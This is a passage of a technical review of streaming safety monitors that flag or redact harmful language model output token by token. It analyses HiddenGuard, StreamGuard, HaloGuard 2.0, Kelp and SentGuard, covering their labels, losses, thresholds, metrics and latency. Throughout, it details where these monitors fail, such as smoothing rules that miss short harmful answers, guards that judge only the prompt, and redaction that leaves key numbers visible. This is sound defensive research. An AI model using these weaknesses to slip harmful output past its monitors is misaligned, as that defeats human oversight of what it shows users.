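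*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only hidden states the model has already computed, so it doesn't need later tokens. One of its three scores estimates whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens. The researchers tested it on newer models than HiddenGuard's, Qwen3-8B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4. On 63 harmful prompts given to Qwen3-8B, it increased the average response time by 2.34%. A system can use this forecast to decide when to stop an answer, but the forecast doesn't identify which words to hide.

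### What an F1 above 90% means

Mei and colleagues measure redaction with precision and recall. Precision is the share of what the system redacts that is really harmful, and recall is the share of what is harmful that the system redacts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To decide whether the system has redacted a harmful passage, they use a measure called pass@n%. A continuous harmful passage counts as redacted if the system hides at least n% of its tokens. They report results for n = 100, which requires every token, and for n = 90:

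| Model | Measure | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | pass@100% | 0.8804 | 0.8771 | 0.8788 |
| Llama 2 7B | pass@90% | 0.8909 | 0.9231 | 0.9067 |
| Llama 3 8B | pass@100% | 0.8540 | 0.8667 | 0.8603 |
| Llama 3 8B | pass@90% | 0.8740 | 0.9294 | 0.9008 |
| Mistral 7B | pass@100% | 0.9296 | 0.8687 | 0.8488 |
| Mistral 7B | pass@90% | 0.9550 | 0.9709 | 0.9629 |

HiddenGuard's claim of over 90% F1 holds only under pass@90%. Under pass@100%, the reported F1 scores are between 0.85 and 0.88. Mistral's pass@100% score of 0.8488 is an error, because it is below both precision and recall, and F1 always lies between them. The reported precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.898, so no model reaches 90% under pass@100% even after the correction.

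Lowering n from 100 to 90 in pass@n% changes how many partly redacted passages count as successes, but not what HiddenGuard redacts. Mei and colleagues nevertheless interpret the higher scores under pass@90% as a sign that slightly less strict moderation gives a better balance between safety and usefulness.

A harmless example shows how this can mislead. Take the sentence "The locker next to the gym door opens if you turn the dial to 17 and then to 42." It has 20 tokens if each word, each number and the full stop counts as one. Suppose the system should protect the combination, and someone has labelled the whole sentence for redaction. A system that hides everything except "17" and "42" has hidden 18 of the 20 tokens, exactly 90%, and passes even though the reader can still see the whole combination.

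A system that hides only the two numbers protects the combination completely, but it fails both measures because it hides only 10% of the tokens. A system that hides everything except the word "and" also fails the strict measure. Both measures weight every token equally, though the harm may lie in very few of them. For instructions that depend on a quantity, a temperature or a name, a better test would be whether a reader could still use the visible text.

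These scores also leave it unclear how much harmless text HiddenGuard hides. Pass@n% defines when a harmful passage counts as redacted, but not what counts as a false alarm. A precision of 0.88 could mean that 12% of the redacted tokens were harmless or that 12% of the redacted passages were. Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where harmful text is rarer.

### The activator's near-perfect accuracy

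Mei and colleagues report that the activator is 99.97% accurate on Llama 2, 99.99% on Llama 3 and 99.98% on Mistral. They count it as successful if it triggers within the first 10% of a text's harmful tokens, so it could let through 30 tokens of a 300-token set of harmful instructions and still succeed. They do not define success for harmless texts, where the activator should not trigger at all.

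The reported accuracies do not fit the 999-entry test set, where a single error would reduce accuracy to 99.90%. Adding 999 harmless entries would not resolve the mismatch, since one error in 1,998 gives 99.95%. The figures would match three, one and two errors, respectively, in 9,986 entries, which is the size of the full harmful dataset plus an equally large harmless one, including training examples. They would also match many possible token counts, and Mei and colleagues do not say what they counted.

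The task may also have been easy. The harmful texts came from uncensored language models and the harmless ones from other collections, mostly of ordinary conversations, so the two groups probably differ in topic and style as well as in harm. Wang and colleagues' classifier did well on a similar task just by counting words. High accuracy on such data does not show that the activator would detect one dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless answer about ibuprofen.

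### What each component contributes

To find out whether both classifiers are necessary, Mei and colleagues ran an ablation, a test in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time. In some versions they replaced a component with an MLP, which has no attention:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MLP as the activator | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
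| No activator | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MLP as the router | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| No router | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The ablation probably used Llama 3, because the full system's scores match those for Llama 3 on the strict measure. Replacing the router with an MLP lowers F1 by only 0.03, so most of the router's performance does not seem to depend on attention. Removing the activator lowers F1 by 0.21, and Mei and colleagues conclude that the system needs both components.

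Recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67 without the activator, which is difficult to explain given the decision rule. HiddenGuard redacts a token only if the activator's and router's scores both exceed their thresholds, so removing the activator's condition can only add redactions. Precision could fall, because the router would then also hide tokens in harmless texts. But every harmful token that the full system hides would remain hidden, so recall should stay the same or rise.

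The version without a router has a similar problem. Its reported recall is only 0.76, but if an activator alone hid everything after it triggered, recall would be high and precision low, because it would catch nearly all the harmful tokens and many harmless ones.

The researchers must therefore have changed more than the decision rule. They may have retrained the remaining component, or used the activator to score individual tokens. One definition of the router lists the activator's output among its inputs, although the formula for r leaves it out, and a router trained with that input could get worse without it. The table's caption describes the comparison as one "with and without MLP structures", so even the meaning of "without" is unclear. A developer cannot tell from the large drop how much the activator would improve a router that already works.

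Mei and colleagues also compared the components by plotting their internal vectors with UMAP, which compresses long vectors into points on a flat map. In 200 samples from their dataset, the activator's points for harmful and harmless tokens overlapped heavily, which supports their view that the activator cannot choose individual words. The router's points, from 200 other responses to jailbreaks, formed two clear clusters, which they take as evidence that the router separates safe tokens from unsafe ones. But those responses had no labels, so the plot cannot show that either cluster contains the harmful tokens.

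The HiddenGuard paper also claims to prove that the system reaches the best possible trade-off between safety and usefulness. This assumes that the system classifies every harmful token correctly, but on the strict measure, the router left 12% to 13% of harmful passages at least partly visible.

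## How do the classifiers learn where harm begins and ends?

A classifier can learn where harm ends only if its training data shows this in some way. Most training data for streaming guards marks, at best, where an answer turns harmful. That is enough to train a classifier to stop an answer, but not to redact only the harmful part.

### Spans and onsets

A span label marks the harmful tokens themselves, so it gives both ends of a harmful passage. An onset label gives only the first harmful token, and training then treats everything after it as harmful too. A label on the whole exchange gives no position at all. For the ibuprofen answer, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the training targets would be:

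| Kind of label | First two sentences | Dangerous sentence | Advice about food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Span | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A redaction system that learned perfectly from onset labels would hide the advice about food, so the user would see no more than if the system had stopped the answer.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) give a longer example. A user asked a model to sort four numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast, and the model did all four. Span labels can mark only the email instructions as harmful. An onset label would also mark the breakfast recipe, because it comes after the harmful text begins.

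The end of a harmful passage is sometimes hard to define. For example, "Repeat the last step twice" continues a set of harmful instructions if the reader can see the last step, but it reveals little if the system has hidden that step. Labels made in advance can't account for what the system has already redacted.

### Marking the harmful words

HiddenGuard's router learns from GPT-4o's labels, which mark the harmful spans in 4,993 entries character by character. A span can begin or end in the middle of a sentence, which is right for redaction, but the labels include GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o tagged a whole sentence when only one quantity in it was dangerous, the router would learn to hide the whole sentence. The test would probably count that as a success, because its 999 entries come from the same dataset.

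Li and colleagues built a larger dataset, FineHarm, with about 29,000 prompts and answers. They took answers from an existing safety dataset and added new ones from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried two ways of finding the harmful words:

- They compared the probabilities that an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart gave each token, and marked the tokens where the two differed widely.
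- They asked GPT-4o-mini to make each answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words.

They inspected the results by hand and rejected both methods. An example in their instructions to GPT-4o-mini suggests one problem with the second method. The example shortens "insurance fraud or property theft" to "insurance or property", removing the alarming words, which are often not the ones that would help someone commit the crime.

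In the adopted method, a language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. A program then identifies the part of speech of each word in the harmful sentences. It labels notional words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and leaves function words, such as "the" and "if", unmarked. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts, this method labeled 46% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words as harmful.

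These labels stop when the harm ends, but within a sentence, grammar determines which words they mark. In the earlier sentence about the locker, the rule would mark "locker", "door" and "turn". Li and colleagues don't list numbers among their examples of notional words. If the rule leaves numbers out, a classifier that learned it perfectly would redact the word "locker" but leave the combination visible.

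Li and colleagues compared the three methods by training a classifier on each set of labels. The macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, was 89.9 with the probability method, 92.8 with deletion and 97.9 with parts of speech. These scores measure only how well each classifier judged whether a whole answer was harmful, so they provide little evidence of which labels mark the right words.

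The classifier in that comparison was the Streaming Content Monitor. The researchers fine-tuned the whole Qwen2.5 model beneath its linear layer, so it is more than a probe. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer from its last token. One part of the loss ties the two scorers together:

−ln(1 − a + a · m)

Here a is the score for the complete answer and m is the highest score of any token. If a is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising m to 0.95 reduces it to 0.05. To keep this part of the loss low, the model has to give a high score to at least one token in any answer that it scores as harmful, though the loss term doesn't specify which one. Removing this term lowered macro F1 by between 0.9 and 5.4 points, depending on the size of the model.

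The monitor detected harmful answers after reading 18% of their tokens on average, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version came within 0.3 points of a model of the same size that read complete answers. Li and colleagues designed the training so that each token's score partly reflects what might come next. This helps a monitor stop early, but it could make a redaction system hide harmless words that come before harmful ones.

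### Finding the onset by continuing the answer

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find the onset of harm in an answer that is labeled only as a whole, without asking anyone to mark words. The Qwen team at Alibaba used this method to train a streaming guard called Qwen3Guard-Stream. The procedure cuts a harmful answer off after each token and has several language models continue it. A second guard, which reads complete answers, then labels every continuation. If it labels at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the onset. The team chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

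The continuations alone can place the onset too early because, if the user has asked for something plainly harmful, models may go on to write it even when the text so far is innocent. The team therefore had a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge only the text up to the candidate token. Suppose 18 of 20 continuations (90%) of the first two ibuprofen sentences turned harmful. The last token of the second sentence would pass the first test, but the judge should reject it because neither sentence contains any harm. The first token to pass both tests becomes the onset, and the procedure labels it and every later token harmful.

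"Controversial" is a third class, for text that some safety policies allow and others forbid. To find such text, the team trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and gave this label to texts on which the two disagreed. Doubling the share of safe examples had made a model reclassify some borderline texts as safe, so the point at which a guard labels text harmful depends partly on the mix of its training data.

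People also find it hard to tell exactly where harm begins. The team reports that annotators often disagreed about individual tokens, so it had them mark the first harmful sentence instead. It discarded answers on which they still disagreed, leaving 813 harmful answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within the marked sentence about 86% of the time.

That result is weaker than it looks. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 813 answers and notes that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A program that always flagged the first sentence would do better than the guard.

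Kavumba and colleagues' own guard, StreamGuard, dispenses with the onset. It reads the text so far and predicts how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. To make the training targets, the researchers sampled 16 continuations from a given point, four from each of four models, and had a guard score every completed answer between 0 and 1. The target is the average:

v = (1/16) × (sum of the 16 harm scores)

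If four of the 16 completed answers score 1 and the others score 0, the target is 0.25. The last token of an answer gets that answer's own label instead.

This forecast can be high while the text is still harmless, since a harmless introduction may nearly always lead to harmful instructions. The target also stays close to 1 after the dangerous sentence, because the guard scores the text so far together with its continuation, and every completed answer contains that sentence. Both properties suit a system that stops answers, but in redaction they would hide harmless text before and after the harm.

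Sampling sixteen continuations at each token of a 300-token answer would produce about 4,800. To reduce the computation, the researchers labelled the start of long answers densely and the rest more sparsely, and the results changed little when they thinned the labels further. The choice of models for the continuations mattered more. The trained guard fired on time in 93.8% of the 813 answers when Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, and in 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. The targets therefore partly measure how readily particular models continue a harmful text.

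With all four models, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard fired on time in 92.6% of the answers and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. "On time" means at any point before the end of the first harmful sentence, so firing too early counts as a success. Because all 813 answers are harmful, a guard that fired at the first token of every answer would score 100%. In a separate test on harmless answers to alarming-sounding prompts, StreamGuard wrongly fired on 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better timing did not come from firing more often in general.

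### Learning from a label on the whole exchange

Labels on whole exchanges are the easiest to collect, and Cunningham and colleagues used only these labels to train their probe for Claude. But a harmful exchange usually contains a lot of harmless text, which also gets labeled "harmful".

Take two exchanges with the same question and the same harmless opening to the answer. One then continues with a dangerous sentence and the other with a harmless one. Since attention can't look ahead, the probe must give the opening the same score, p, in both. Under plain cross-entropy, the kind of loss that also trains the signal of HiddenGuard's activator, an opening token costs the following across the two exchanges:

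−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

The slope of this sum is −1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.5. The sum is about 1.4 there, compared with about 4.6 at the sensible score of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, even though the opening contains no harm. With more exchanges that share this opening, the score would settle at the fraction that later turn harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives the most weight to the tokens that already have the highest scores in their exchange. Write z for a token's logit, the number that the probe computes before applying the sigmoid, and ℓ for the token's cross-entropy. In its simplest form, the loss for an exchange is

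L = Σₜ aₜℓₜ, where aₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The weights aₜ add up to 1. In a simplified case, a harmful and a harmless exchange each have two tokens, the same opening and a different ending. If every logit starts at zero, every weight starts at one half. The opening's score stays at 0.5 because the two exchanges push it equally hard in opposite directions. The endings have different hidden states, so training can raise the logit of the harmful one and lower that of the harmless one.

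Suppose those logits have reached 1 and −1. The opening's weight is then 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 in the harmful exchange and about 0.73 in the harmless one. With the weights held fixed, the push on a logit equals the weight times the error in the score. The harmful exchange therefore pushes the opening's logit up by 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13, while the harmless one pushes it down by 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37. The logit falls overall, which further reduces the opening's weight in the harmful exchange.

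Once the endings have reached logits of 4 and −4, the total losses for the two exchanges are as follows, with plain cross-entropy averaged over the tokens in each:

| Score of the opening | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.982 | 2.04 | 4.03 |

Of these three scores, 0.5 gives the lowest plain cross-entropy and 0.018 gives the lowest weighted loss. With the weighted loss, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score until evidence of harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the weights also concentrate training on the token with the highest score, which is most likely to cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report that this loss, together with averaging the logits of neighbouring tokens, was crucial to the probe's performance.

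The weighted loss also affects how the probe scores text after the harm. If the advice about food gets a low score, it has little weight in the harmful exchange, so training hardly penalizes the probe for that low score. But no label rewards the low score either. Whether and how quickly the score drops after the dangerous sentence depends on how long traces of that sentence remain in the hidden states.

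Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also do without token labels in *NExT-Guard*. They start with Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard that judges complete answers, and argue that its hidden states must register harm as the text goes along for it to reach a verdict at the end. To read that information, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each position in the list is called a feature. Many features respond to one recognizable subject, which makes them easier to interpret than the numbers in the hidden state.

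The researchers look for features that distinguish harmful samples from harmless ones. For each sample, they take the highest value that a feature reaches at any token. They then compute

s = (mean in harmful samples − mean in harmless samples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

If a feature's highest value averages 3 in harmful samples and 1 in harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, its s is 2. The classifiers typically use the 32 features with the largest s. A token's risk score is the sum of its values for those features, each multiplied by that feature's s. A value of 2.5 for the example feature therefore adds 5 to the score.

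Fang and colleagues' method doesn't need token labels, but it still depends on training. Although they call it training-free and propose using published autoencoders, they trained one on the guard's hidden states for their main experiments. The guard was also trained, using labels on complete texts.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks of answers, against 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. Its lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the other guard scored 63.7. The two were nearly level on Aegis 2.0 (82.9 against 82.7), and NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails (81.2 against 84.6).

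Fang and colleagues compared where three guards first flagged harm in 300 answers with the first token that human annotators had marked as harmful. NExT-Guard's first flags followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag answers earlier, before the harmful text had appeared. The researchers chose answers in which the harm was easy to locate, so ordinary answers would probably be harder for all three guards.

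A score built from the features active at each token can fall when the subject changes, so this method might find the end of a harmful passage as well as its beginning. Fang and colleagues could have tested this with the annotators' marks, but they report results only for the beginning.

### When the guard judges the prompt

Even with precise labels, a guard can take the shortcut mentioned earlier and judge only the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0*, a technical report by the guard's developers at Astroware AI, documents such a case. The developers first trained the guard on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were unsafe. To find where the harm began in each unsafe answer, a judge model quoted the first harmful passage and a program located the quotation in the text. If two judges disagreed about an answer, the developers excluded it from the loss.

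They also weighted the loss five times as heavily for the 16 tokens on either side of the onset of harm, so that the guard would learn when to fire. This extra weight hardly ever applied, because only 3,122 of the unsafe answers (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. The rest were harmful from the first token, so they contained no change from safe to harmful text for the guard to learn.

To find out what the guard had learned, the developers built 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other never does. The guard handles a pair correctly if it fires on the harmful answer and not on the safe one:

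| Where the guard fired | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only on the harmful answer | 13.9% |
| On both answers | 45.8% |
| On neither answer | 40.4% |
| Only on the safe answer | 0% |

Flipping a coin for each answer would get a quarter of the pairs right. In the last row, the guard never got a pair the wrong way round, as it sometimes would have if it were classifying the answers themselves but doing it badly. It mostly gave both answers the same label, as it would if it were classifying their shared prompt. On the harmful answers, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm.

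Other training sets offer the same shortcut to some degree. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers follow harmful prompts. The dataset also has 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts, which make the shortcut less reliable, but a classifier that used only the prompt would still be right about 78.5% of the time. In StreamGuard's training data, all the unsafe answers follow unsafe prompts.

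The HaloGuard developers first tried relabeling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then gave each safe answer an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary. In an early version, different models wrote the two answers in each pair. The guard got 88% of the matched pairs right, but its average score on public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers suspect that it had partly learned to recognize the two models' writing styles.

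For the final version, the same model wrote both answers in a pair, and a separate judge checked the labels. The developers generated 106,043 of these counterfactual answers, about half of them unsafe. Of the unsafe answers, 51.2% begin with harmless text. The model wrote that text and the harmful continuation separately, so the developers knew exactly where the harm began.

They fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the new answers and then averaged the weights of the two models. The average F1 score across six public benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks with the most safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts, as expected if the guard now relied less on the prompt. The merged guard still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of safe ones.

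HaloGuard's score of 83.6 equals that of the best version of Qwen3Guard that waits for complete answers, and is 1.7 points above the score Kavumba and colleagues report for StreamGuard on the same six benchmarks. The comparison favours HaloGuard, though, because its developers chose the new training data partly by studying the first guard's errors on those benchmarks. They blocked exact copies of the test answers and screened out near-duplicates, but the data still targeted the kinds of mistake the first guard had made on the tests. They also report a score of 83.3, which they describe as held out, but it corrects only for choosing the firing thresholds on the test data.

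The benchmark labels are uncertain as well. When the developers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the guard, they blamed 19.4% on wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% on differences in safety policy, with some errors counted in both groups.

*HaloGuard 2.0* gives no matched-pair result for the released model, so how far the correction removed the shortcut is unknown. The closest evidence is from an earlier round of the same work, in which the corrected model alone had a macro F1 of 76.3 and an onset recall of 72.6%, apparently the share of answers that turned harmful late that it caught. Averaging it with the first guard raised macro F1 to 81.0 but cut onset recall to 47.6%. The released model is also an equal average, so averaging probably improved its benchmark score but made it worse at detecting harm partway through an answer.

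The version for 17 languages has no labels marking where harm begins in languages other than English. Its main training set labels only whole answers, so the developers treated each unsafe answer as harmful from its first token. This version reached an F1 of 83.1 on a multilingual benchmark, but the benchmark scores whole answers and doesn't measure whether the classifier detects harm at the right moment.

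Even the English guard learns only where harm begins, because its labels count every token after the onset as unsafe. Writing answers in separate pieces could easily provide labels for where harm ends, too. A developer could add a harmless ending after the harmful piece, label it safe, and pair the result with an answer whose middle piece is also harmless. The guard would then have to learn from the text when to lower its score.

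## When do token scores justify acting?

A token classifier can make a mistake at any of the hundreds of tokens in an answer, so a system that acts on every high score will often redact harmless text. The system can wait for more evidence before acting, but then it either shows more harmful text or delays the display.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false redaction in a harmless answer of n tokens is

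1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless answer is about 39%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a p of about two in a million, which would be very hard for any classifier to achieve. Adding a gate is an easier way to reduce wrong redactions. If a second classifier must first flag the whole text, as HiddenGuard's double threshold requires, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of a wrong redaction falls to about 0.4%.

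In practice, errors on different tokens are correlated, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and every token in an answer follows the same prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an intermediate version of its guard in which 37.4% of the false positives came within the first three tokens. At the first token, when the guard had little text besides the prompt, the average score was 0.59 for harmless answers that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not.

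Clustered errors affect fewer answers but damage each one more. At a false-flag rate of 0.1% per token, a thousand harmless 500-token answers contain about 500 false flags. Independent flags would affect about 393 of the answers, whereas flags in runs of ten would affect at most about 50. But clustering can make a gate less useful. If an alarming prompt causes errors in both classifiers, the gate opens on the answers in which the token classifier is most likely to err. In the worst case, every harmless answer that opens the gate has a false redaction, and the share of harmless answers wrongly redacted is 1% rather than 0.4%.

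Li and colleagues used real text to measure the effect of repeated judgements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them whole and 36.8% when it ran after every token, even though they had chosen how many flagged tokens were needed to trigger it. The increase probably comes partly from the extra chances to err and partly from the unfinished text, which the classifier had never seen in training. Their own monitor, which is the same size but was trained on token labels, wrongly flagged only 2.3%.

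### Counts, runs and averages

The simplest way to require more evidence is to count flagged tokens. Li and colleagues' monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, wherever they occur. Raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because the count never goes down, however, false alarms accumulate in long answers. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the monitor with k = 4 would wrongly stop about 0.2% of harmless 500-token answers but almost three-quarters of harmless 5,000-token ones.

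A rule can instead require consecutive flagged tokens. If errors were independent, two false flags in a row would occur in only 0.05% of harmless 500-token answers. But if each false flag had a 50% chance of being immediately followed by another, the figure would be about 12% at the same error rate per token. Requiring a short run therefore protects much less against clustered errors than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

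*HaloGuard 2.0* combines a run with a higher threshold for single tokens. Writing pₜ for the score at token t, the guard fires if

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

A single very confident score satisfies the first condition, and moderate evidence that persists satisfies the second. The guard then keeps its verdict regardless of later scores.

Cunningham and colleagues average the scores instead. In training, their probe for Claude uses a sliding-window mean, the plain average of the logits at the latest 16 tokens. They introduced it because one token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange. In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average:

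eₜ = a · zₜ + (1 − a) · eₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the new logit, eₜ₋₁ the previous average, and a the weight of the new logit. Older logits count for less and less. The reason for the switch is that the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits. The moving average was not tried in training, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

Two short series of scores show how the rules differ. For simplicity, the moving average here uses the scores themselves rather than their logits, starts at zero, gives each new score a weight of 0.5 and fires at 0.6:

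| Token | Series A: score | Series A: average | Series B: score | Series B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The two-arm rule fires on both series at the third token. It fires on A because 0.98 exceeds 0.975, and on B because 0.75 and 0.72 both exceed 0.70. The moving average also fires on B at the third token, but it does not fire on A.

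Whether to ignore A depends on the third token. The same scores could come from "kill" in "kill the lights", in which case the two-arm rule has raised a false alarm, or from the one name or quantity that makes the answer dangerous, in which case the moving average has missed it.

Averaging logits instead of scores gives confident tokens more influence. A score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.9 and a score of 0.1 has a logit of −2.2, so with the same weight, the average would cross an equivalent threshold on series A. A longer window would suppress the spike again. If the other 15 tokens in a 16-token window all score 0.1, the average logit corresponds to a score of about 0.14.

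Heavy smoothing also makes a system miss short harmful answers. After n tokens with the maximum score of 1, a moving average that started at zero equals 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.5, it passes a threshold of 0.6 at the second token, so it can never flag a one-token answer. With a = 0.1, it needs nine tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that rules based on long runs or window averages do well on benchmarks because most harmful answers there are long, so the overall F1 doesn't reveal the failure on short ones. Its developers therefore required the English guard's rule to be able to fire on harmful answers of one to three tokens. The version for 17 languages doesn't meet this requirement because it needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675.

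No choice of thresholds suits every kind of text. Tuning HaloGuard's thresholds separately for each benchmark raised its average F1 by about three points, but operators can't know in advance which benchmark a request will resemble. With the same thresholds for every benchmark, the English guard wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless answers in WildGuardTest and 27% of those in Aegis 2.0.

### A learned memory

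A moving average gives every new score the same weight, whether the token is "the" or the name of a poison. *Kelp* describes a module that learns how much weight each token deserves. The module has 20 million parameters and reads the hidden states of the model it protects. It keeps a vector called the risk state, s, and updates it at every token:

sₜ = (1 − z) · sₜ₋₁ + z · cₜ

The candidate, cₜ, is a new estimate that the module computes from the current hidden state and the previous risk state. The update gate, z, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the same two inputs. If one number in the risk state is 0.2 and its candidate is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 moves the number to 0.27 and a gate of 0.9 moves it to 0.83. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. With a constant z, the update would be an exponential moving average.

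The full method also pushes each state further in the direction it has just moved, in practice by 1/2048 of the last change. This is meant to help anticipate rising risk, but the push is too small to help much.

The training labels cover only whole answers, so the loss adds assumptions about when harm appears. It treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, it penalizes changes in the score, especially decreases. These assumptions suit answers that turn harmful late and stay harmful, but seem less suitable for answers that are harmful from the first word, which are common in safety datasets.

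*Kelp* reports F1 in two ways. One uses only the score at the last token, and the other counts an answer as flagged if any token triggers, as it would in a live stream. The difference between them shows what a bare threshold costs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from the WildGuard dataset:

| Version | F1 at the last token | F1 if any token can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on single hidden states | 0.241 | 0.498 |
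| With the risk state | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| With the new loss | 0.667 | 0.412 |
| With both | 0.846 | 0.833 |

With the risk state alone, the classifier judges complete answers almost as well as the full system, but its F1 falls to 0.509 when any token can trigger it. The ordinary loss trained it only to be right at the end of an answer. On S-Eval, another dataset, the risk state alone scored 0.901 under the same condition, so the size of the problem depends on the data.

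Two older probe designs, DSA and ShieldHead, did badly on image-and-text prompts, probably because they flagged every answer. In one of those test sets, 110 of 200 answers are harmful, so flagging all 200 gives a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. Both designs had an F1 of 0.71 when any single token could trigger a flag. Kelp's F1 was 0.80, only 0.09 higher than flagging everything would give.

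Letting any token trigger a detection increases false positives less on Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset. Kelp's false positive rate rose from 2.0% using only the last token to 3.6% using any token, while the share of harmful answers it missed fell from 1.6% to 0.9%.

The module is fast. Generating 1,024 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt took 22.68 seconds without it and 23.10 seconds with it, an increase of 1.88%, or about 0.42 milliseconds per token. The percentage is small partly because the test used slow software that took about 22 milliseconds per token. On a faster server that took five milliseconds per token, the same 0.42 milliseconds would add about 8%.

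### Waiting for the end of a sentence

A guard can also make fewer judgements. *SentGuard* describes a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the question and the answer so far each time a sentence ends. In the paper's timing simulation, an average answer has 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten, so the guard makes 16 judgements instead of 160. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 7.4% of harmless answers would allow an error rate of about 0.48% per sentence, but only 0.048% per token. A guard that waits for the end of a sentence can also read the whole sentence, which should make each judgement easier.

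Averaged over five benchmarks, the sentence guard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. On the same benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges every token, averaged about 70% and 9.3%. The sentence guard did not raise fewer false alarms on every benchmark. On WildGuardTest, it wrongly flagged 4.49% of harmless answers, compared with 4.00% for the token guard. On Safe-RLHF, the sentence guard wrongly flagged 15.2%.

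The researchers counted the two sentences from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so a guard that flags the text too early still gets credit. StreamGuard's timing test also gives credit for flagging too early.

Training on partial answers made a large difference, as it did for Li and colleagues. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences, while the version also trained on partial answers flagged 88.7%.

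The guard's speed matters because users wait for its results. *SentGuard* reports an average of 36 milliseconds per check. If the model paused for every check, 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. The proposed system instead checks one sentence while the model writes the next. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes before the next sentence does, and only the last check adds a delay. At 320 tokens a second, a sentence takes about 31 milliseconds, the checks fall slightly behind, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

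These figures come from a simulation with average lengths, and they measure the time until the answer finishes. Before any text appears, at 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 200 milliseconds for the model to write a ten-token first sentence and another 36 milliseconds for the check. With a 40-token first sentence, the total wait would be more than 800 milliseconds.

### Delay, exposure and context

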